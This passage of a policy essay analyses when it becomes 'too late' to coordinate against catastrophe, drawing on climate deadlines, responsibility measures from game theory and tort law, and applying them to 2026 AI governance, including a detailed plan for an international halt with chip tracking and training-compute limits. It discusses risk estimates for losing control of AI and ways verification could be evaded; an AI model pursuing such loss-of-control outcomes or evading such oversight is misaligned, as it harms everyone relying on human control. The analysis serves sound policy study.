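The reasoning about incentives can carry over where the real incentives are similar. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't tell their players that the game was about the climate, and they thought the results applied equally to space debris, antibiotic resistance and fisheries. They saw the same pattern in climate diplomacy. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 named 2°C as a limit, but countries' voluntary pledges were too small to meet it. That fits their explanation, but also others, such as the high cost of cutting emissions.

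In a bargaining model, Yildiz found that an uncertain deadline can speed up agreement, while in threshold experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg found that an uncertain threshold destroys cooperation. The results differ because Yildiz's model requires both sides to accept a deal, so neither can leave the work to the other. In the threshold game, each player can leave the work to the others, and doing so makes disaster only a little more likely. An AI treaty between two indispensable governments would be more like Yildiz's model. If dozens of companies each had to slow down by some unknown amount, their situation would be closer to the threshold game.

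In such cases, Barrett and Dannenberg recommended changing the incentives rather than relying on fear of the threshold. Their main example was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries that don't join, so a country gains by joining if enough others do, even if no one knows exactly how much damage the ozone layer can take.

### Should experts announce a deadline?

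Climate researchers disagree about whether it helps to give the public a date. Henk Dijkstra, who worked on the 2018 calculation of a climate deadline, favoured doing so. In the European Geosciences Union press release *Deadline for climate action*, he hoped that "having a deadline" might make politicians feel more urgency. His colleague Matthias Aengenheyster added that a point of no return has the advantage of including information about time.

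*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) argues against setting a deadline for climate change, in response to news headlines that gave the world "12 years" to avoid catastrophe. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, reported that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. The headlines took their figure from the early end of that range.

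The twelve-year figure was an early estimate of when the world would reach 1.5°C on the default path. It didn't mark either of the two points of no return, so it didn't give the public the deadline for action they needed.

#### The objections

Asayama and colleagues thought deadlines would do more harm than good. They did accept that a countdown is easier to grasp than a temperature or a quantity of carbon, and that it may have helped the youth climate movement grow.

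Policymakers under pressure may extend a climate deadline instead of meeting it. They can let temperatures exceed the limit and promise to bring them down later, or they can reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which would stop the warming without reducing emissions. Asayama and colleagues compared this to borrowing time, and warned that governments would have to keep borrowing if they never removed the carbon.

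A deadline can also encourage governments to declare an emergency, which they might use to justify more authoritarian rule. It can make people judge a policy only by whether it meets the date and ignore whether it is fair. It may also appeal mainly to people who are already worried and alienate everyone else.

Their most fundamental objection was about credibility. Countdown clocks suggest that disaster will strike on a set date, but most of the harm from climate change will probably be gradual or intermittent. If the date passes without a disaster, people may stop believing climate scientists.

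#### How strong the objections are

The evidence on both sides is thin. Dijkstra expressed a hope, and Asayama and colleagues wrote a commentary that did not test how people react to deadlines. Later events fit the prediction about extensions. Axios' *The dangers of "overshooting" the Paris climate targets* (2024) reported that most energy plans already assumed the world would exceed its target and cool down afterwards. But governments might have made the same plans without any deadline, because emissions had not fallen.

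Calls for authoritarian politics are also hard to blame on deadlines. The Bennett School (2021), which repeats many of the same objections, cites James Lovelock's call to suspend democracy to fight emissions, but he made it in 2009, nine years before the twelve-year countdown.

The objection to treating the point of no return as a cliff edge is weaker for extinction or a permanent loss of control, because neither can be reversed. But if the chance of preventing them shrinks slowly, a single date still does not show that decline.

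The objection about credibility applies more strongly to AI deadlines because the last possible point for coordination can pass unnoticed. A warning that it's too late could be correct and still seem foolish for years. Speakers can reduce the problem by explaining that the date is the last chance to start acting, so that nobody expects a disaster that day, but listeners may still forget the distinction.

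Deadlines also raise the question of what to say when they expire. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy published an essay in *Nature* called "Three years to safeguard our climate". When the three years were up, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked, "Now what?" The 2017 essay had said that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising or stayed level after 2020. The word "almost" left a reason to keep trying in 2021, but the title didn't include that qualification.

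## What each definition implies for blame

Each definition of "too late" suggests a different group to blame. If the point of no return is the first missed chance to coordinate, one could blame those who missed it, because they set the course for catastrophe and everyone after them only failed to correct it. If it is the last possible chance, one could blame those who missed that one, because only their failure left no remedy.

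Suppose that in the example of the four summits, every government has a new leader at each summit. Blaming the first miss then means blaming the leaders who met in year 1, while blaming the last means blaming those who met in year 5.

The world in that example was heading for catastrophe before anyone met, so the leaders in year 1 didn't set its course. They failed to change it, as did the leaders in years 3 and 5. The charge fits better in the version where a law was set to stop AI development until governments repealed it in year 3. Whoever repealed the law put the world on the path to catastrophe. But they deserve blame for the repeal, and different people may have let that year's summit fail.

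Nothing could help after the year 5 summit failed, but whether a summit is the last useful one depends partly on things its participants don't control. If halts had taken a little longer to carry out, the year 3 summit would have been the last useful one. The leaders who met then would have taken all the blame for exactly the same conduct, because their officials worked slowly. Philosophers call it moral luck when we judge people for something that depends partly on factors beyond their control.

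### The but-for test

Courts often start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. A halt agreed in year 1, year 3 or year 5 would have prevented the catastrophe, so each of those failures was necessary for it. The test clears only the leaders who met in year 8, when an agreement would have come too late. It gives no reason to single out the first or the last of the three earlier failures.

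Three separate failures can each be necessary for the same outcome. If a burglar reaches a vault through three successive doors that three guards forgot to lock, any one of the guards could have stopped him, so none of them can defend himself by blaming the other two.

The but-for test works badly when a second cause was ready to do the same harm. Suppose one company releases a dangerous AI system on Monday, another releases one on Tuesday, and the first system takes control before the second can. Without the first release, the catastrophe would have happened a day later, so the test clears the first company.

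### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern deal with such cases by counting the fewest other facts, *k*, that would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on a particular act. The act's degree of responsibility is then 1/(*k* + 1), or zero if it wasn't a cause.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of his voters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If he wins 11–0, five others would have had to switch before one voter could change the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

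The catastrophe would have depended on the first company's Monday release if the second company had not released on Tuesday. That is one change, so the first company's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The second company's is zero, although it was just as reckless. Chockler and Halpern reach the same figures for two children who throw rocks at a bottle, one of whom hits it first. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes a different measure, based on game trees, that gives each child 1/2.

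For the summits, the formula gives each of the three useful failures a degree of 1, because a success in its place would have prevented the catastrophe without any other change. The degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares of a total.

The formula does distinguish between people who attended the same summit. Suppose ten governments attend each summit and a halt needs seven signatures. In year 1 only four sign, so two other governments would have had to change their minds before any one refusal mattered, and each of the six that refused has a degree of 1/3. In year 5 six sign, and each of the four that refused has a degree of 1. The leaders who refused in year 5 have a higher degree only because their summit came closer to success, not because it came later.

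A government can therefore reduce its degree of responsibility by refusing alongside many others. People seem to judge in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple but-for test did. This is evidence of how people judge, but their judgements could be mistaken. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements need.

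### When success was uncertain

Real summits can fail even if everyone tries. Suppose an attempt to agree on a halt has a 0.5 chance of success in year 1, 0.4 in year 3 and 0.2 in year 5. Before the first summit, the risk of catastrophe is the chance that all three attempts fail, which is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24.

| Summit | Chance of success | Risk before the summit | Risk after it fails | Increase | Gap between failure and success |
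|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Year 3 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Year 5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |

The failure in year 3 raises the risk most. But success at any of the summits would have cut the risk to zero, and the gap between the risk after failure and the risk after success is largest in year 5, at the last useful summit. The last useful summit always has the largest gap, whatever each summit's chance of success. The failure that raises the risk most can come at any summit, and would come in year 1 if that summit had a 0.8 chance of success.

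The increase equals the gap multiplied by the chance of success. In year 3, for example, it is 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.32. It measures how much worse the failure left things than people could reasonably have expected just before. The three increases add up to 0.76, the whole rise from 0.24 to 1, so one can use them to divide that rise among the summits. The gap measures how much depended on the result, which a negotiator would want to know when deciding how hard to try.

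Neither number measures blame yet, because a low chance of success can have different causes. In year 5 the chance might be only 0.2 because dangerous systems have spread so widely that a halt would probably fail. Leaders who didn't try would then have given up a small chance of success. But if it is 0.2 because the leaders are stubborn, their stubbornness makes the increase in risk smaller and so reduces their blame. If they had been certain to refuse, the summit's failure would not have raised the risk at all. A measure of blame should therefore use the chance that a serious attempt by the leaders would have succeeded.

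One of the measures that Heitzig and Hiller propose in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) has this feature. They draw the situation as a tree in which people's decisions and chance events are separate branching points. They calculate the lowest risk still achievable after each decision, and hold people responsible only for increases that their own decisions caused. If nobody tries at any of the summits, the leaders are responsible for increases of 0.24, 0.32 and 0.20. If the leaders in year 1 try and are unlucky, they are responsible for nothing, and the others are responsible for a total of 0.52.

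The leaders in year 1 would still be responsible for 0.24 if they didn't try and the year 3 summit then succeeded. Heitzig and Hiller discuss a similar case, in which someone hesitates before rescuing a stranger and luckily gets a second chance. The stranger survives, but the rescuer has still gambled with his life. If she doesn't take the second chance either, one can argue that she has failed twice and should carry more responsibility than someone who failed once. The same argument would apply to a government with the same leader at every summit.

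Heitzig and Hiller also describe a stricter standard, which blames only the person whose decision turned a possible harm into a certain one. This is a precise version of the argument for blaming the last miss. If nobody tries at any summit, the leaders in year 5 get all the blame. But if those leaders try and are unlucky, chance makes the catastrophe certain and nobody is to blame, which is hard to accept when two earlier groups never tried. Heitzig and Hiller think the standard distinguishes too little to be of practical use when chance plays a large part.

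### The last clear chance

The law once had a rule that favoured blaming whoever had the last chance to avoid the harm. In the English case of *Davies v Mann* (1842), an owner left his donkey on a public highway with its legs tied. According to *Davies v. Mann* in H2O's online collection of legal casebooks, the defendant drove his wagon at a "smartish" pace and ran the donkey over. Under the rule of contributory negligence, an owner whose carelessness had helped to cause his loss could recover nothing, but the court still made the driver pay.

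The case gave rise to the doctrine of last clear chance. Casebriefs' *Davies v. Mann*, a summary for law students, explains that a careless defendant is liable if he could have avoided the accident after the plaintiff no longer could. Salmond's *Law of Torts*, quoted by the legal research company Alexi, reasons that the driver could have avoided the donkey by taking reasonable care, and that he had to take that care even if the donkey was wrongfully there. Without such a rule, drivers would have had less reason to slow down for anything others had carelessly left in the road.

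But last clear chance was an exception to a harsh rule that put the whole loss on one side. William Prosser, a leading scholar of American tort law, attacked that rule in 1953. The casebook chapter *Plaintiffs' Conduct* quotes his suspicion that courts had found the rule a convenient way to limit the liabilities of growing industries. In the following decades, many American states let careless plaintiffs recover part of their damages. Once a court could hold the owner 30% at fault and the driver 70%, it no longer needed a special rule to make the driver pay for everything. Many courts dropped last clear chance or treated it as one factor in dividing the loss.

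Shared fault also gives better incentives. If only the last person pays, owners have little reason to keep their donkeys off the road. Similarly, if people blamed only the leaders in year 5, earlier leaders would learn that they could safely leave the problem to their successors.

The doctrine fits the summits poorly because it settled claims between two careless parties, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no part in either failure. The leaders in years 1 and 5 are more like two careless drivers who hit the same pedestrian, and neither driver's fault excuses the other.

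#### Choices that interrupt responsibility

A later choice can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of blame for the outcome. If someone carelessly leaves a can of petrol in an unlocked shed and a stranger uses it to burn down the neighbour's house, most people blame the stranger for the fire. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré built their theory of causation around such judgements. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, identifies the theory's two main principles as abnormality and choice: people treat unusual events and free human choices as causes, and tend not to look for earlier ones. He argues that psychology experiments support both principles as descriptions of how people judge.

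The failure in year 5 is unlikely to count as such an interruption. Those leaders failed to stop a danger that others had left, whereas the stranger deliberately used one. *Legal causation*, from the Hong Kong legal information service CLIC, explains that courts also consider how independent the later event was. Leaders who have just failed to agree have good reason to expect that their successors may fail too, so the later failure is not very independent of theirs.

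If leaders agreed on a halt that worked and a company secretly broke it, the company's choice could relieve the leaders of blame, provided they had taken reasonable steps to enforce the halt.

### What early leaders may assume about later ones

The leaders in year 1 might say that they expected a later summit to succeed. Philosophers have studied a similar problem involving only one person. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) gives the example of Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, which would let someone else write the review.

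*Possibilists* think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. *Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, judge each option by what he would actually do if he took it, so they think he should decline. Critics of actualism usually object that it releases him from a duty because of his own bad habits, while critics of possibilism object that its advice leads to the worst outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the debate concerns how a person's free actions relate to her moral obligations.

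For the leaders in year 1, actualism is the more demanding view. Ignoring uncertainty, postponing the halt is harmless if their successors agree on one in year 3, so a possibilist can treat postponement as part of a good plan. An actualist asks what the successors would actually do. If they would fail to agree, postponing leads to catastrophe, and the leaders in year 1 can't defend themselves by saying that their successors could have agreed on a halt.

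The reverse is true of an ambitious treaty. Suppose it works only if later leaders renew it, and a lapse would start a worse race than the present one. An actualist who expects it to lapse would choose a weaker agreement that needs no renewal, just as Procrastinate would decline the review.

But Procrastinate can write the review if he chooses, whereas the leaders in year 1 don't control their successors, so they can reasonably plan around other people's likely failures. A government that rejects a treaty because it would break the treaty itself has a much worse excuse. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's point that the right set of options depends on which question one is asking. For example, "Should we postpone?" and "Should we postpone, and bind our successors to agree in year 3?" can have different answers.

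Early leaders rarely know what later ones will do. *Probabilism* proposes a position between the two views for cases where the future is open and a person's later free choices are a matter of probability. If we add the chances of success back in and assume that later leaders will at least try, skipping the summit in year 1 raises the risk from 24% to 48%. The leaders who skip it can't excuse doubling the risk by hoping for the best, even though they haven't made disaster certain.

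Heitzig and Hiller are stricter. They assume that everyone has free will, so they don't let predictions about other people reduce anyone's responsibility. Under their approach, a leader in year 1 can't use "The others would have refused anyway" as an excuse unless the others had already refused.

### Ignorance and cost in 1952

People who miss a chance may also plead that they didn't know about it, or that taking it would have meant giving up too much. Vannevar Bush's attempt to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952 is a good case for judging both excuses. Acheson turned him down, and nobody put the idea to Truman. Bundy's account is not detached, since he had been executive secretary of the panel Bush sat on.

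#### What they knew

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) counts an agent as blamable for an outcome only if the agent knew how to prevent it. This clears Truman, who had not heard of Bush's plan. It also clears Acheson, and would have cleared even Bush if he had kept quiet, because nobody in Washington knew how to make Stalin agree. Taken alone, the requirement excuses almost everyone whenever success depends on a rival.

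Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame is more useful here because it doesn't require certainty. It averages a person's degree of responsibility over all the situations he thought possible before he acted. If Acheson thought his refusal had a 10% chance of deciding the matter and would otherwise make no difference, his degree of blame was 0.1.

The average can also use what someone should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had no idea of the danger, he has no blame judged by what he knew, but a lawyer could argue that he should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Truman's case is similar. The proposal by Fermi and Rabi had been in his government's files since 1949, and Bundy thought a president had a duty to understand nuclear matters for himself. If Bundy was right, Truman's ignorance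 was a partial excuse at best.

#### What it would have cost

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use a formula for cost that Halpern had developed with Max Kleiman-Weiner:

degree of blame = *δ* × (*N* − *c*)/*N*

Here *δ* is how much less likely the outcome would have been if the person had acted differently, and *c* is the extra cost of doing so. *N* is a number larger than any possible cost, and it determines how much a given cost reduces the blame. If a postponement had a 10% chance of preventing the thermonuclear arms race and an extra cost of half of *N*, the degree of blame for refusing it would be 5%.

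Stopping was hard in 1952 because officials had spent more than two years building up the programme. Those who launched it in 1950 had therefore made it harder for anyone to stop later, so part of Acheson's excuse is a reason to blame them. Some of the difficulty may also have been less fixed than it looked. Writing about the 1950 decision, Bundy complained that Acheson treated public and congressional opinion as a constant, when a president should treat it as a variable.

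The choice of *N* matters even more for extinction. Losing an election is a large sacrifice to make to prevent a minor accident, but few people would accept avoiding that loss as an excuse for letting everyone die. *N* would therefore have to be so large that ordinary political losses hardly reduced the blame.

This does not make anyone in 1952 guilty of causing the arms race, because the evidence does not show that a postponement would have prevented it. At most, some people threw away a chance to prevent it. That chance may well have been smaller than the one their predecessors threw away in 1950, even though more depended on it.

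### Who is to blame within a failed summit

The examples so far treat the leaders at each summit as one group that succeeds or fails together. In a real negotiation, some governments refuse, others agree but get no deal, and many have no influence on the outcome.

Judging each government separately can leave nobody responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) counts an agent as responsible for an outcome only if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented that outcome, whatever others did. In its example, a nuclear launch needs the president's authorisation and officers to turn their keys. If the launch doesn't happen, nobody is responsible for that, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch alone. A halt that needs several governments' signatures has the same structure. If all the governments refuse at once, none of them is responsible by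 this definition, because none could have guaranteed a halt.

Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, found that such gaps disappear if one also counts higher-order responsibility, which concerns how responsibility came to be distributed. A government that had insisted on a unanimity rule might be responsible in this sense for leaving no single government able to secure a halt.

Friedenberg and Halpern start from the group instead. In their example, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each is almost sure that ten others will overfish, so he does too. Each man's effect on the outcome is close to zero, yet the fishermen as a group are plainly to blame. How much blame they deserve depends on how hard it would have been for them to coordinate. They deserve little if no two of them speak the same language, but a lot if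 they could easily have imposed a fine on overfishing. Being unwilling to impose the fine doesn't excuse them, and the first-missed definition likewise counts an opportunity as open even when people are unwilling to take it.

#### Dividing the blame

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame among its members using the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory. A member's share is the average amount by which she increases the group's blame when she joins, taken over every order in which the members could join one at a time. The group's blame depends on what the group could have done.

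In one example of this definition, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill, and five members vote no. Members can press one another to vote yes, but doing so requires some sacrifice. A member who voted no, and for whom switching would have required a large sacrifice, gets a blame of about 0.073. If switching had required a quarter of that sacrifice, her blame would be 0.120. If she had voted yes, her blame would still be 0.022, because she could have put more pressure on the others. A government that signs a treaty that later fails may likewise deserve a little blame.

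Friedenberg and Halpern's method allows each person only one action, so it can divide the blame for one summit but not for a series of them.

Four countries attend the year 5 summit. A halt needs country A, which leads in AI, and at least one of B and C. Country D has no AI industry and no influence. If A, B and C all refuse and we ignore costs, A gets 2/3 of the blame, B and C get 1/6 each, and D gets none.

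Now suppose that C signs, while A and B refuse without knowing what the others will do. The measures agree about everyone except B.

| | A (refuses) | B (refuses) | C (signs) | D (no influence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedenberg and Halpern's share | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Heitzig and Hiller's risk taken | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

B's share is zero because its signature would have changed nothing. The treaty needed A's signature and either B's or C's, and C had signed but A had not. Chockler and Halpern give B one-third responsibility, because its refusal would have been decisive after two changes, A signing and C refusing. Heitzig and Hiller's risk-based measure gives B full responsibility, because B couldn't rule out that its refusal would prevent the treaty.

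The last answer seems the most convincing for blame. B refused just as A did, and only luck made its refusal harmless. But the measure can be too severe. Heitzig and Hiller show that in votes with three or more options, it can hold a small group fully responsible however that group votes. They tested four measures and found none clearly the best.

The measures also differ on whether blame has a fixed total. Friedenberg and Halpern require the members' shares to add up to the group's blame. Heitzig and Hiller don't, and they point out that two people who shoot the same victim may each seem more than half responsible. Friedenberg and Halpern mention an older objection by the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew, which nobody can divide among the ingredients.

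D gets no blame under any of the three measures, and most people are in D's position. It may be fair to say that humanity missed its chance, but blaming humanity would include billions of people who had no say. Still, it would be wrong to clear everyone without a seat at the summit. Friedenberg and Halpern count lobbying politicians as one way the fishermen could have coordinated, and citizens who could easily have pressed their governments may share some of the blame.

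### Blame for the past and duty in the remaining window

Blame depends on past chances to act, and duty on the chances that remain. Heitzig and Hiller note that many climate policy discussions equate a country's responsibility for past warming with its cumulative emissions, but base its duty to act on its population or wealth. They criticise both measures as crude, but a rich country with low past emissions could still have little blame and a large duty.

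One of Heitzig and Hiller's measures of duty is the difference between the highest and lowest risk that people can still bring about. Before the year 1 summit, the leaders can still end up with a risk anywhere from 0.24, if everyone tries at every summit, to 1, if nobody does, so their influence is 0.76. It falls to 0.52 before the year 3 summit and to 0.20 before the year 5 summit. A one-in-five chance of preventing human extinction still gives those last leaders an overwhelming reason to try.

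Leaders' duty to seek a halt also doesn't depend on whether they missed earlier chances. A leader who takes office in year 4 is not to blame for the first two failures, but if her country's signature is indispensable, she has as strong a duty in year 5 as a leader who has been there from the start. Similarly, a government that was ignorant of the danger in year 1 can't plead ignorance in year 5 if it has since read the warnings.

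Arguments about blame can get in the way of an agreement. If one government refuses to sign until another admits fault for the missed chance in year 1, both may lose the chance in year 5. They could agree on the halt first and leave fault to a later inquiry, as long as the treaty itself deals with any broken promises that make a government hard to trust.

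## Both definitions applied to AI in 2026

Anyone who claims that humanity has passed the first-missed point for AI has to name a coordinated action that people failed to take. There are three obvious candidates. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause, and no pause followed. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped a promise to pause. In September 2026 the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord instead of a binding one. For any of these to qualify, the actors must have been able to take the missed action, the action must have been enough to prevent the catastrophe, and the default path after they missed it must lead to catastrophe.

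### Candidates for the first fatal miss

In the 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories could have done so, since few of them could train such a system and the letter explained the pause's purpose. But six months would probably not have been enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) plan for a halt that may last decades, and think that even five years might be too short. The six-month pause could have led to a longer one, but then the longer one would be the missed opportunity.

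Anthropic's decision fails the first condition because the company made it alone, so there was no coordinated action to miss. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it will no longer do so unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. The change is more like the repeal of the law in the example of the four summits, because anyone who had relied on the promise lost a reason to think the default path was safe. However, the promise bound only Anthropic, while the law would have stopped every developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a pause by one company would probably gain less time.

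The accord of 29 September does better on the first condition. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the accord's terms. The signatories could have made the terms binding, and their unwillingness doesn't count as an obstacle. But a binding American agreement would still have left out China and everyone else. Scher and colleagues think even a pact between the United States and China would hold only until the next-closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years, unless someone enforced it worldwide.

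If they are right that a worldwide halt would work, the meetings between Trump and Xi Jinping are stronger candidates than any of these. The two leaders could have started a halt together, and MIRI's draft treaty was available by the end of 2025. Trump and Xi met three times the following year, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The first of those meetings would then be the first-missed point, unless an earlier chance would also have worked.

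### Does the default path end in catastrophe?

No candidate qualifies as a point of no return if the default path is safe. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, think it isn't. They compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and, using their own judgement, rate the risk of losing control under each. They rate it high under light regulation, which they consider similar to the present, and in an American race for dominance; medium in a stand-off where countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects; and low only under an international halt.

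Many of the experts who warn about AI are less pessimistic. Scher and colleagues say many put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Some of these figures also include disasters unrelated to misalignment.

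None of these estimates makes catastrophe more likely than not. Someone who believes them and uses that standard should conclude that the default path probably does not end in catastrophe, so humanity hasn't passed the first-missed point. This is a better argument against the three candidates than claiming the danger is imaginary, because people who take the danger seriously can accept it.

It doesn't clear anyone of negligence. Missing an agreement that would have cut a 10% risk of extinction to 2% would be a terrible failure even if humanity then survived. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

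A forecaster who puts the risk at 10% may be assuming that governments will step in when AI becomes more frightening, so the risk may be higher if everyone keeps acting as they do now.

### What a halt would require

The last possible point for coordination depends on whether a halt could work and how long it would take to set up. Scher and colleagues give the most detailed plan for a halt.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. Other countries could gain security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses if they joined, and might face sanctions if they didn't.

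Next, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Training an advanced system takes thousands of these expensive, specialised chips, so they are easier to control than software. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because few companies can make them. Nobody could then keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

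The plan also limits the total number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a system.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict enough that developers could not train some existing models again, though people could keep using existing copies. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would be prohibited. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system.

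The limit on chips slows down anyone trying to exceed the training limits with a hidden set of chips, though it doesn't prevent it. An H100 can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

Inspectors would check that the chips in monitored facilities were running existing systems and not training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the checking.

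Finally, the coalition would restrict research, because better methods would otherwise let people build more capable systems within the same limits on computing. The ban would cover work that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

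Countries that refused to comply would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition might eventually act to disrupt their projects. The halt would last until researchers had shown over several years that they could solve alignment problems and there was agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence.

### How delay makes a halt harder

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to train a system of the same ability falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level. If the trend continued, a system that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would soon take far fewer. Developers could then train it on fewer chips, so inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips.

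| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips that could do the work of 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

After a little more than four years, training such a system would no longer need approval. Negotiators could lower the thresholds to keep up, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

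Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have little warning of another jump that size.

The hardware is spreading too. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but might appear once governments saw what superintelligence could do for them. China is also trying to make its own advanced chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy. He thinks China is probably many years behind, but if it caught up, a coalition would have to track two supply chains.

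There may also be an earlier deadline within the remaining window. As long as nobody has trained a dangerous system, governments need to control only training. Afterwards they would also have to control who runs the system and on what hardware, which would require much more intrusive inspections. They would need the same controls for a system that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find the better methods that the research ban is meant to prevent.

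All this fits the assumption in the example of the four summits that a halt takes longer to carry out each year, but it does not show when the last-possible point falls. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out at once. If the trend has continued, by the end of 2026 developers who stay within the upper threshold can train systems that would have needed about three times as much computation a year earlier.

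### Objections to the plan

Neither government wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues accept this, and propose starting with measures that build confidence and adding stricter ones as support grows. If "feasible" means politically likely, it may already be too late. It is not too late on the institutional reading, because the two governments have the power to sign a treaty and start looking for chips.

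It is less clear whether the verification technology is ready. Each country would suspect the other of hiding chips, so neither could rely on voluntary declarations. Remote methods of checking how chips are used are at an early stage, and owners could evade some of them by refusing software updates. Work on verification could start without a treaty. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that RAND, an American research organisation, has advised the United States to develop technology for verifying potential agreements. RAND's goals include keeping an American advantage, so someone could want this technology without supporting a halt.

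One objection to the plan is that it leaves the chips in existence, so a country that left the coalition might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could give the others a decade or more to respond. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version partly so that people could keep the benefits of current AI, and partly because they thought it more politically acceptable.

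The research ban looks like the weakest part, because ideas are easier to hide than data centres and the plan works only if little research escapes the ban. If the ban slowed progress so that the computation needed for a forbidden training run fell by a factor of 1.7 a year instead of 3, the run would drop below the monitoring threshold in eight to nine years instead of four. That would help, but Scher and colleagues want to be able to sustain the halt for decades. The ban would therefore have to stop almost all progress, including towards kinds of AI that need far less computing power.

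Others object that a government with the power to track chips and researchers could use it against its opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Here they assume that the technology would obey those people, although they doubt that it would.

Nobody has tried a regime like this, so there is no strong evidence that it would work. There is also no strong evidence that it has become impossible, so nobody has shown that the last possible point for coordination has passed.

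### What the recent warnings mean

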